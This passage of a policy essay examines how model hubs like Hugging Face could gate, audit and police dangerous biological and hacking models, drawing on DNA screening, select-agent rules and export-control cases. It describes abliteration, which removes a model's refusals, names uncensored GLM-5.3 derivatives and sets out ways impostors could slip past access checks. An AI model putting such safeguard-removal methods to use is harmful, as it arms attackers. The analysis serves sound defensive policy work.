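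- **Identity and scientific record (level 3).** Someone speaks to the applicant by phone or video, or inspects a government-issued document. They also look for publications, conference appearances or an employer that does relevant work. The applicant may have to complete training on preventing misuse.
- **A documented project (level 4).** Someone examines grant papers or evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project, and can contact a colleague there who knows about it.

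Even the top step is less strict than the checks of DNA suppliers, who often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval for their riskiest orders. Carter reasons that a model can only produce a design, which someone would still have to build in a laboratory. That is reasonable for a protein tool, but a hacking model's output can do harm as soon as someone runs it.

Software can do nearly all of the email step, so the step can handle almost any number of applicants. A hub could also use the shared login systems that universities already use to confirm to journal websites that a reader is a current member. These checks would stop many casual misusers and anyone unwilling to leave a trail, but they wouldn't have stopped Harris for long. Instead of inventing a letterhead, he could have invented a company with a domain name and a one-page website, which would take an evening to set up and cost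 about $20. An insider wouldn't need a fake company, since every student at a real university would pass.

Checking identity and scientific record takes a person's time. At the wage Acelas and colleagues assume, their $14.04 pays for about 16 minutes of work. If each of SAM 3.1's 79,176 downloads in one month had come from a new applicant (certainly an overestimate), checking them all by hand would have taken about 130 people working full time. With AI help, about ten might be enough. A level 3 biological model would attract far fewer applicants, perhaps a few hundred a year, and one trained employee could handle them alongside other work.

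An impostor now needs a convincing identity as well as a website. They could use a real scientist's name and publications, but they would also need a forged document or a face that passes on video, and AI tools make both easier to fake. Most people of moderate skill would probably give up or look for a different model. This check does almost nothing to stop a legitimate scientist with bad intentions, who has a real passport and real publications.

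The project step suits tens or hundreds of applicants. Even at the £73 cited for checking a flagged DNA order, 500 applications a year would cost £36,500. Contacting a colleague is probably the most valuable check, provided that the reviewer finds the colleague's phone number independently instead of using one the applicant supplies. An impostor would then need an accomplice inside the institution. A malicious insider could still apply with a genuine vaccine project and also use the weights for something else. The colleague might notice odd behaviour but couldn't see what the model was doing.

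It isn't obvious who should do these checks. Publishers know their own models best, but Carter reports that many academic groups lack the money and the staff. Even the simple email step could lapse when the student who ran it graduates. A hub could run the checks more consistently, and could verify a person once for many gates. DNA suppliers have discussed something similar. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an account of the US government's consultation on its screening guidance, records proposals for a list of pre-approved customers. If a hub did this, one stolen account would open every gate, so the hub would still have to ask about the person's project for each of the riskiest models.

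Carter suggests that research funders and journals could run platforms for the communities they already know. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has committed to a platform for its own biological models. A funder that has read a scientist's grant application and paid for the project has already done most of the checking that the top step requires. One small foundation in Carter's case studies shares datasets with no formal checks, because it has worked mainly with people it already knew.

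Such arrangements favour people with connections. Experts Carter interviewed worried that legitimacy tests would disadvantage scientists at new or poor institutions, especially in the Global South, and one wanted a human to make the decisions for that reason. Others doubted that foreign researchers would trust a platform run by the US government. One pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could cost them funding or make them targets for intimidation.

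The ladder would need different evidence for hacking models. Many good security researchers are self-taught, work alone and publish under pseudonyms, so a search for university jobs and journal articles would miss them. A hub could instead look at flaws they have reported to software companies, which often credit the finder publicly. Ten years of such reports under one pseudonym would be good evidence of skill and of some past good conduct, but the hub would still not know the person's real name or have an employer to call.

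## Records, inspections and test orders

A supplier can check its customers and still hand something dangerous to the wrong person, often without finding out. The ATCC discovered its mistake with the plague vials only because Larry Wayne Harris grew impatient and phoned. Audit here means any way of finding out afterwards whether a control worked. Suppliers can keep records of what they handed over, officials can inspect the people who received it, and someone can pose as a customer to test whether the supplier carries out its checks. Hubs could adopt records and test orders fairly easily, but they could do much less with inspections, since the thing to inspect would be a file on a private computer.

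### What suppliers and users write down

Laboratories that hold select agents keep the most detailed records. eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records*, the federal rule for animal diseases, requires an accurate, current inventory of every agent in long-term storage. Laboratories must also record who takes material out and who enters the rooms, and keep these records for three years.

DNA suppliers work under looser rules. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) treats record-keeping as part of good screening, but it is only guidance. The 2010 version recommended keeping customer details, ordered sequences and shipping addresses for eight years, the same time American prosecutors have to bring certain terrorism charges.

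A 2024 framework went further, requiring suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers to keep order records and report suspicious orders, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). However, each supplier vouched for its own compliance in a statement that it posted and renewed every January, and promised to tell customers and funders within 72 hours if it stopped complying. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that relying on suppliers' word left dangerous gaps, and proposes outside audits. A 2025 executive order overrode the framework, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what comes next as uncertain.

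| Who keeps the record | What it shows | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent laboratory | Stock of each agent, who handled it, who entered the rooms | 3 years |
| DNA supplier | Customer, sequence, dates and shipping address | 8 years, under the 2010 guidance |
| Exporter | Contract, invoice, destination and stated use | 5 years |
| NIH data user | Research done, publications and security incidents | Reported yearly until the project closes |
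| Publisher of a gated model | Username, email address, status and time of each request | As long as the publisher chooses |

Unlike a DNA supplier's records, which show what it shipped, a publisher's access report on Hugging Face shows only who requested access. The publisher can get the report by clicking a button but isn't required to. If a doctoral student gates a model and then leaves the university, there may be no one left there who has ever looked at the list.

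Hugging Face could easily fix most of this. Its software has to check a token before it sends anyone a gated file, so the hub could record which account downloaded which version of the model, and when. At 200 bytes per entry, a log of the 79,176 downloads of SAM 3.1 in one month would take up about 16 megabytes. The hub could also keep the log itself for a fixed period, rather than rely on the publisher to do so.

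A hub would also see activity across all its publishers. If five publishers of hacking models refuse the same account in a week, only the hub knows about all five refusals. DNA companies have no such overview, because each sees only its own orders.

Detailed logs create privacy risks for honest users. A list of everyone who downloaded a dangerous biological model would interest a foreign intelligence service, and Carter found that some scientists already worry about identifying themselves. European privacy law also limits how long a company may keep personal data without a good reason. A hub could reasonably keep long, detailed logs for the few dozen riskiest models and very little for the rest.

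### What inspectors find in laboratories

Records can be wrong, so the Federal Select Agent Program inspects laboratories. Inspectors visit before a laboratory may start work, usually return when it renews its registration every three years, and sometimes arrive unannounced. They examine the rooms and paperwork, and often check that the laboratory has corrected faults from the last visit.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections, according to its annual report. It received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release, a term that covers events such as a needle prick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that hadn't known what a patient's sample contained, reported 190 of the releases. Medical checks or treatment were given to 945 people, and nobody fell ill.

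Of the nine reported losses, one was material that the laboratory later found. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as when someone used up a vial without updating the inventory. These are the latest annual figures for losses and releases. For 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program has published only a summary of its inspection reports. It issued 164 reports and twice found something serious enough to demand immediate action.

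The absence of reported thefts is good news, but an inventory can't prove that none occurred. Laboratories report their own losses, which they find by counting vials. A thief who swabbed a culture and grew the bacteria at home would leave the count unchanged. An inventory would be much worse at detecting the theft of a model, since copying a file leaves the original intact.

Besides using inspectors, the programme has two government offices that take confidential reports about safety and security. They received one report in 2024 and have had no more than five in any year since 2015. A publisher could set up a similar reporting channel for organisations that hold its weights, because a colleague might notice a copy on a personal laptop long before an outsider did.

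### Following exports abroad

American export officials can't visit every foreign buyer, so a specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky deals. An officer, usually posted to an American embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer, asks to see the goods, and checks that the buyer is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

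The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that the bureau selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. Most of these exports were presumably harmless, so the share of sensitive exports selected was higher, but the audit doesn't report that share.

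The bureau also lost track of checks it had decided to make. Of the 642 it selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, auditors found 99 still open, and nobody had made the visit for 23 of those. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had gone, but the specialist back home hadn't processed the result on time. Thirteen of those checks had unfavorable results, but the bureau hadn't added the companies to its watch list, so those companies could have kept buying without extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's tracking software can't send reminders, and supervisors had to open each case to see whether it was overdue.

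Visits can also be inconclusive. The Inspector General's companion report on Russia and Belarus, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023. Buyers passed 544 and failed 38. Officers couldn't complete the other 94, for reasons such as not finding the business or not being let in. Specialists were also haphazard in choosing which deals to check. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed either didn't know the bureau's guidelines for choosing or didn't use them.

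The State Department runs separate checks on exported weapons, with worse results. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable. A later article by the firm puts the figure for fiscal 2025 at just under a third. Officials pick deals that already look suspicious, so neither department's failure rate shows what share of all exports is diverted.

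When these checks work, it is because a machine can be in only one place. An officer who finds it installed on the right factory floor knows that it isn't in a missile plant. Someone who had downloaded a model could show the officer the file running on the right computer for the right purpose, and still have given a copy to a missile plant.

### Why nobody can inspect for a copied file

The NIH has faced this problem for years, because genomic data is also stored on other people's computers. It mostly relies on institutions to protect their copies. Since January 2025, researchers who get or renew access have had to attest that their systems meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, or an equivalent. The standard has about a hundred requirements on matters such as encryption, passwords and logs of who opened which files. Researchers must report a breach to the NIH within 24 hours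 of discovering it and describe any incidents in their yearly report.

The NIH has published short accounts of past data-management incidents. In some, researchers used data for a project that the agency hadn't approved, or shared it with colleagues who had no permission. The accounts cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Similar data-use agreements also haven't stopped approved researchers from exposing data from UK Biobank, a British health database.

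A standard like the NIH's could apply to the weights of a very dangerous model. If only 30 organisations had them, the publisher could include a right of inspection in each contract and send an inspector to check that the weights were stored on a locked-down server, that few people could reach them, and that the logs recorded every transfer. The inspector would learn whether a leak was likely but not whether one had already happened, because a skilled insider could copy the file without the logs recording it and keep it on an encrypted drive at home.

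For the same reason, nobody can prove that they have given up a model. A laboratory that leaves the select agent programme, as three organisations did in 2024, has to document that it destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered laboratory. A company could let an inspector watch it wipe a server, but the inspector could not rule out other copies.

Inspection becomes impractical once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model file. The publisher doesn't know where their computers are and has no right to enter their homes. Police could get a warrant to search a particular person's computer, but they would first need a reason to suspect that person.

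### Posing as a customer

A test order shows what a supplier does when it doesn't know anyone is watching. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company, gave a London house as its address, and ordered a short piece of the smallpox virus's DNA. The piece was harmless by itself, and some biosecurity specialists objected that buying it was only the first of many difficult steps. But the story showed that many suppliers weren't screening every order. As Epstein and colleagues recount, seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices, and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive, though others replaced it.

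The Government Accountability Office tested export controls the same way. It reported in 2009 that its investigators had used a front company and false identities to buy a dozen sensitive items from American suppliers, including parts that can be used in nuclear weapons and guided missiles. Most of these sales were legal, because a purchase inside the United States generally needs no export licence. The investigators then posted dummy versions of some items to a country known as a smuggling route, and nobody stopped the parcels.

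In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the largest test of DNA suppliers (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*). They ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, along with pieces of the gene for ricin from some of them, after telling law enforcement in advance. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and had the orders delivered to the office of a non-profit that had no laboratory. They designed the orders so that any company following the US guidance of the time should have spotted them and contacted a biosafety officer.

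Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped pieces of the influenza virus. One of them asked for evidence that a third party had approved the work, but only because it had noticed the ricin, and it sent the influenza pieces without comment.

Several of the 36 companies told the team afterwards that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway, because the pieces were legal to sell and harmless individually. They said a company that delayed such orders to ask questions would lose customers to one that didn't. The result therefore doesn't show that all 36 had poor software. A supplier that misses a dangerous order fails the test in the same way as one that notices it and decides not to ask, but better software would help only the first.

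Telling companies about the problem didn't solve it. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to all of them, the team placed new orders with eight American companies outside the main industry consortium, this time without disguising the influenza pieces. All eight shipped them, and none asked for authorisation or checked the customer's identity.

Edison and colleagues gave suppliers more than 90 days' warning before publishing, and pointed them to a free screening system that could detect all the orders. Esvelt helped to found the organisation that offers it. Some makers of commercial screening software said they would update their products. A legal duty seems to have worked better than advice. After a French rule on dangerous DNA became widely known in 2024, more suppliers to French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had turned down free ones.

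Suppliers have difficulty partly because they can't easily find out who is entitled to what. Esvelt (2024) said in written testimony to the US Senate that "there's no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate." The MIT team proposes a public register. A researcher would log in, enter the sequences they need and describe the project, or upload an approval their institution has already given. They would then receive a digital certificate that a supplier's software could check instantly. The team also wants a system that tracks regulated orders across companies and countries, and regular test orders to check that everyone complies. China would have to take part eventually, because its suppliers have an estimated 40% of the world market and the test didn't include them.

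In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues tested the screening software rather than the companies that use it. They used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They made none of the proteins, so they could only estimate which versions would still work. The programs missed many of the altered versions. The team confidentially told the software's makers and helped them write patches, after which the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work.

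That repair was much faster than anything that followed the MIT test, probably because it required a few software developers to improve a product, and no company had to turn away paying customers. Some of the study's data was dangerous to publish, so the researchers put it behind a manual gate run by IBBIS, which reviews each applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose.

### Testing a gate with false applications

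Anyone could test a hub's gate in the same way, by applying under a false identity and seeing whether the publisher approves. Only manual gates are worth testing, since everyone who applies gets through a click-through gate. The SAM 3 user who reported instant approval after switching to an American university in effect ran such a test, but this is a single case.

A proper test would need the consent of senior people at the hub and the publisher, but the staff who review applications shouldn't know about it. The testers could use both false and genuine applicants. Some of the false ones might type the name of a real university, others might set up a small company with a website, and a few might borrow the identity of a real scientist who had agreed to take part. The genuine applicants should include people who tend to look suspicious, such as independent researchers and scientists at little-known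 institutions. The test would show how many impostors the gate admits and how many honest people it turns away. It would fill a gap, because Acelas and colleagues' comparison of human and AI screeners included no impostors.

The test would be safer and cheaper than buying DNA. Testers could stop as soon as the publisher approved the application, without downloading anything, and the hub could then delete the account.

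Small tests can be misleading, though. A gate that lets through one impostor in ten would still reject all of 30 false applications about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). To rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, testers would need about 300 false applications, which might be more than a small publisher receives from real people in a year.

Even a low failure rate matters because an impostor can try again. With a one-in-ten chance each time, an impostor who applied from seven unconnected accounts would have a better than even chance of getting in. Testers should check whether the hub notices when a rejected applicant returns under another name.

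Testers should also check more than the access request form. ARI wants DNA suppliers tested with orders for suspicious sequences and orders from suspicious customers, and hubs could be tested in equivalent ways. One tester could take a harmless gated model, retrain it slightly, upload it under a new name without a gate, and see whether the hub notices. Another, after being refused access to a model, could spend an hour looking for an ungated copy or a substitute.

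Who runs the test affects how far others can trust the result. A hub's announcement that it passed its own test is little more credible than the statement a DNA supplier posts every January. A government body such as CAISI or AISI, or a university group like the one at MIT, could run the test more credibly. The tester should give the hub time to fix any weaknesses before publishing, because a detailed account of how impostors got through would help others do the same.

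The hub could publish its own figures between tests. The select agent programme's annual report is a good example. According to the report, the programme approved 4,210 requests for individual access in 2024 and turned down 18 people. For each dangerous model, a hub could report how many people applied, how many of them a person checked, how many the publisher refused, how long applicants waited, and how many users later lost access and why.

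Refusals are hard to interpret without tests. Eighteen refusals in a year may mean that the FBI check deters criminals from applying, or that it fails to identify them. If a hub reported 18 refusals, the same two explanations would be possible, and testing the hub with false applications would be the best way to find out which was right.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If a gated model turns up on a torrent, the publisher will want to know who leaked it. The investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters shows what this could involve. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories. Scientists had found four unusual mutations in the spores from the letters, and eight of the samples contained all four. All eight led back to a single flask in Bruce Ivins's laboratory. This work took years and didn't identify who was responsible. More than 100 people could have had access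 to the spores, so investigators had to narrow the list with other evidence, such as records of who worked late. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

The spores had mutated by chance, but copies of a model are identical unless the hub marked each one before the download. Without marks, the publisher can still use the model's version history to narrow the search. If the leaked file matches a version that was on the hub for only two weeks, the leak must have started with someone who downloaded it in those two weeks. For a model with 5,000 approved users, this might leave 200 people, which is perhaps few enough to question, though too many to accuse.

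Either method needs a log of downloads that is kept long enough for investigators to use. A copy may circulate privately for years before it appears in public, and an export case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, according to the Inspector General's report on Russia and Belarus. A hub that deleted its logs after six months would often have no records left to give investigators.

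Investigators then have to link the account to a person. If the publisher checked a passport or spoke to the user's employer, it can tell them who the user is. If it has only an email address, the police must request records from the email company and the internet provider, possibly in several countries, and a careful leaker will have used a VPN and a throwaway address. Even a verified user may be innocent, because someone else could have stolen their access token or copied the file from a shared drive at work. Investigators would have to examine the user's computers for signs of a break-in, and the user may have replaced those computers by then.

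## Penalties, takedowns and withdrawal of access

If investigators trace a leaked model to a person, that person may have broken a licence but no criminal law. By contrast, a technician who took home a vial of plague would risk prison, and a whole university could lose access to genomic data if one of its researchers misused it. The table lists the main American penalties.

| Offence | Who is liable | Who imposes the penalty | Maximum for each violation |
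|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing a select agent without registration | The person who has it | Federal court | 5 years in prison |
| Breaking the select agent rules | Laboratory or employee | Health department | $500,000 for an organisation or $250,000 for a person, before inflation |
| Breaking export law deliberately | Exporter, buyer or middleman | Federal court | 20 years in prison and $1 million |
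| Breaking export law in any other way | The same | Commerce Department | About $375,000, or twice the value of the deal if that is more |
| Misusing NIH genomic data | Researcher and institution | NIH | Loss of access, and possibly of grants |
| Illegal bulk transfer of sensitive data | Whoever makes the transfer | Federal court or Justice Department | Nearly the same as for exports |
| Breaking a model's licence | User | Publisher, by suing | Loss of the licence, plus damages |

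### Thomas Butler and the missing plague

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing from his laboratory. After dozens of FBI agents arrived, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew the statement, and nobody has established what happened to the vials.

Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of 22, including lying to the FBI about the vials, and convicted him of 47. Three of the convictions concerned plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence, in a parcel labelled as laboratory materials. The other 44 were about money, mainly payments from drug companies that Texas Tech said belonged to the university. He got two years in prison and a $15,000 fine, and had to repay the university about $38,000.

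The case began because Butler reported a problem himself. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general that the case could discourage scientists from working on dangerous diseases. It could also discourage them from reporting losses. A publisher of gated models would have the same difficulty, because it needs users to admit to a leak while there may still be time to warn people.

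Criminal cases against scientists are rare, and the select agent programme can punish a laboratory more quickly by suspending its work. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent in the laboratory. The university didn't report the infection, although the rules required it to. When the CDC found out the next year, it suspended all of the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million. The suspension also stopped the work of scientists who had done nothing wrong, which gave them and their managers a strong reason to watch their colleagues in future.

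### Who must screen DNA orders

The legal position of DNA suppliers changed twice in autumn 2026. California enacted a gene synthesis law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The May version of the bill banned the sale in California of synthetic DNA, and of the benchtop machines that make it, unless the seller followed the 2024 federal screening framework. The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) put the penalty in that version at no more than $1,000, which is unlikely to deter a large supplier.

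Five weeks later the White House replaced the 2024 framework. President Trump had ordered the revision in May 2025, and it was 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who buys synthetic DNA with federal life-science funding will have to use a certified supplier. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

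Unlike the old framework, the new one has serious penalties. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and their software instead of relying on the suppliers' own statements.

However, the penalties depend on federal money. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and so could someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria for himself. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the government encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

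Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The proposed fines are up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. A House bill, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Many in the industry want a law. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks for mandatory screening and says that many large suppliers already screen. A legal duty would stop less careful competitors from undercutting those that do.

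The European Commission proposed a biotechnology law in December 2025 that would require suppliers across the EU to screen orders, but it was still a draft in the summer of 2026. American rules may spread faster than European ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that if suppliers must screen in order to sell in the United States, many foreign companies will do so to keep their American customers. Z.ai would lose much less by being cut off from American customers, because it gives GLM-5.3's weights away.

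### Export cases against a company and two smugglers

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a Californian chip-design software company, pleaded guilty to breaking export law and agreed to pay about $140 million, or about 3% of its annual revenue. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold software and equipment at least 56 times over about five years to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university under American trade restrictions. The sales were made under the name Central South CAD Center, but some employees knew the customer was the university.

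Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer, used a lie to get past a control similar to a model hub's gate. An American chipmaker gave customers access to its design technology through a web portal. Shih's partner got them access by posing as a customer who wanted chips only for use in the United States, and Shih had the chips sent to China. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $300,000. Someone who lies on a model hub's form to get a hacking model may have told much the same lie, but the worst likely consequence is losing the account.

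Recent smuggling cases involve larger sums. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 after he and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia AI chips using false paperwork. He faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors in his case could trace shipments and payments, which a free model download does not involve.

Foreign developers are harder to punish. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, without going to court. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that such listings were "on the table" for Chinese AI companies. His comment followed accusations that Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, had copied American models through distillation, so the complaint was about commercial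 theft rather than dangerous capabilities. The threat may not change much. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 despite having been on the list since January 2025.

### Losing access to genomic data

The NIH can suspend a researcher who misuses controlled-access data, and can extend the suspension to the researcher's institution. It often restores access once the institution has dealt with the problem. Scientists also care about their reputations. In 2009 a Yale researcher retracted a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* because it used NIH data that other scientists still had the exclusive right to publish on.

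The NIH sometimes withdraws access to its data even when users have done nothing wrong. In April 2025 it cut off all institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It could do this because every approved user had an institution with a known address, which a model hub does not have for its users.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk transfers, which covers the same six countries, punishes whoever hands over the data. A company that sells a genomic dataset to a Chinese buyer can break the rule even if nobody misuses the data. A deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The rule is too new to tell how strictly the department will enforce it.

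### The Llama licence and the Chinese army

A model licence is a private agreement, so the publisher has to enforce it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT by retraining an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers had described the work in a paper five months before the Reuters report.

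Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized" and broke its acceptable-use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology. Meta doesn't seem to have sued anyone. A few days after its statement, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to the rule the Chinese researchers had broken.

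Meta seems to have had few other practical options. It could have declared the licence void, but the researchers would still have had the file. It could have sued in China, but a court there would have been unlikely to rule against the army. Even in an American court, Meta would have had to show what it had lost through misuse of a model it had released for free. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program sets them rather than a human author. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only people who accepted it, and someone who copied the file from a friend might have no legal obligation to the publisher.

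Özcan and colleagues conclude from the episode that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what a licence allows. GLM-5.3's licence places no restrictions on use. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it couldn't control how people modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Someone who uses a model to break into a company can be prosecuted, but the crime is the break-in, not the download. Sentences can be long. Uren reports that in July 2026 two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider, aged 18 and 20, each got five and a half years in Britain for their part in an attack on London's transport authority, but the attack had happened in 2024. Allison Nixon, an expert on juvenile cybercrime, says the FBI waits until young hackers turn 18 before arresting them, and that teenagers who don't think about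 the future are hard to deter. Many casual misusers of open models may be hard to deter for the same reason.

### What Hugging Face removes

A hub can act against a model without going to court. Everyone who uses Hugging Face agrees to its terms, and the company can remove their files or close their account. Its content policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to transmit or generate malicious code.

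In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Abliteration removes refusals by finding and suppressing the part of a model that produces them. Stokel-Walker found several similar models still on the hub a month later. The removed model's uploader, Audnai, was offering another abliterated GLM-5.3, behind a click-through gate, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Another group described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one model and not others.

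Hugging Face's policy doesn't make clear which models it bans. If "designed to" means that the uploader advertised the model for attacks, the ban covers the ransomware model as well as the one that Hugging Face removed. But uploaders could then avoid the ban by renaming the model without changing its weights. If "designed to" means that the model can write malicious code, the ban also covers the original GLM-5.3 and most other good programming models. Hugging Face seems to apply a standard between these two, perhaps because it acts mainly on complaints and hasn't received one about every model.

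The number of models without safeguards makes consistent enforcement difficult. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new ones on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026 (about 27 a day). Anyone can report one, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. The person reporting labels the problem as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a fault or "other". The page has no private channel for reporting that a model is dangerous, so a detailed warning could advertise the model.

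Even clear violations can stay up for a while. In May 2026 a repository disguised as an OpenAI model infected Windows computers with software that steals passwords and other data. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, it recorded more than 240,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though automated accounts had inflated its popularity. The hub's moderation problem also extends beyond hacking. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which also broke the content policy.

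GitHub is more explicit about what it allows. In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub welcomes dual-use material for security research and says it will restrict this material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack. This rule is sensible for code that exploits one flaw, because the code loses most of its value once people install the fix. It suits models less well, because attackers can use a model to find new flaws for years and will have their own copies by the time anyone notices widespread abuse.

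Leaving some of these models up also helps defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its July 2026 breach because the hosted models it first tried refused to analyse evidence that contained real attack commands. GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A policy that removed every model that would discuss attacks would have left the company worse prepared. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

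Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes milder options than removal: making a model less visible on the site, or asking the uploader to gate it or make it private. Gating would be a reasonable response to an abliterated hacking model, since defenders could still apply for access. But if the uploader runs the gate and leaves it on automatic approval, as Audnai apparently did, the gate only adds one click to getting the model.

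Removal can also prompt people to make more copies. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models before the ban and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. The payment companies had changed Civitai's policy quickly because Civitai needed them to collect its income, but they had no such influence over the users.

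### Why institutions police their members

An anonymous hub user who breaks the rules can lose only an account, even if certain to be caught. A university, by contrast, watches its staff because it can lose far more than any of them could pay. Suppose it receives $400 million a year in federal grants and estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a careless laboratory will cost it a year's funding. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, enough to pay several people to train researchers and check their work.

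Unlike a publisher, the university also knows when someone leaves, which computers they use and whether their project exists. It can discipline them for conduct that a prosecutor would never pursue. Most people who handle controlled data or pathogens have more to fear from their employer than from the police, because the employer is much more likely to find out.

A hub could get some of this effect with a sponsor rule, under which only members of an approved organisation could download its most dangerous models. The organisation would name someone to manage access, promise to report leaks promptly and remove members who broke the terms. A member who passed on a file would lose access. If the organisation had ignored warnings or covered up the leak, all its members would lose access to every gated model on the hub for a year.

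The threat of losing access works only on organisations that want something from the hub later. It would deter a security company that needs each new model, but not a shell company set up to get one file. The hub would therefore have to make sure that new sponsors had something to lose. It could ask them for a deposit of, say, $50,000, and return it after two years without a breach.

Such a rule would hurt many honest users. Few independent security researchers could pay the deposit or find a university to vouch for them. A company that runs a bug bounty programme could sponsor some of them, since it already knows their work. Universities might also refuse to take part. The NIH offers them research money along with the obligations, but a free model comes with no money, and a cautious university lawyer could decide it isn't worth the risk. A sponsor facing a heavy penalty would be tempted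 to hide a leak, so the hub should be much more lenient with sponsors who report one within a day or so.

A sponsor rule would therefore suit a model with few users and no good substitute, such as a biological tool trained on restricted pathogen data. If a hacking model like GLM-5.3 required a sponsor, people would download a rival's model instead.

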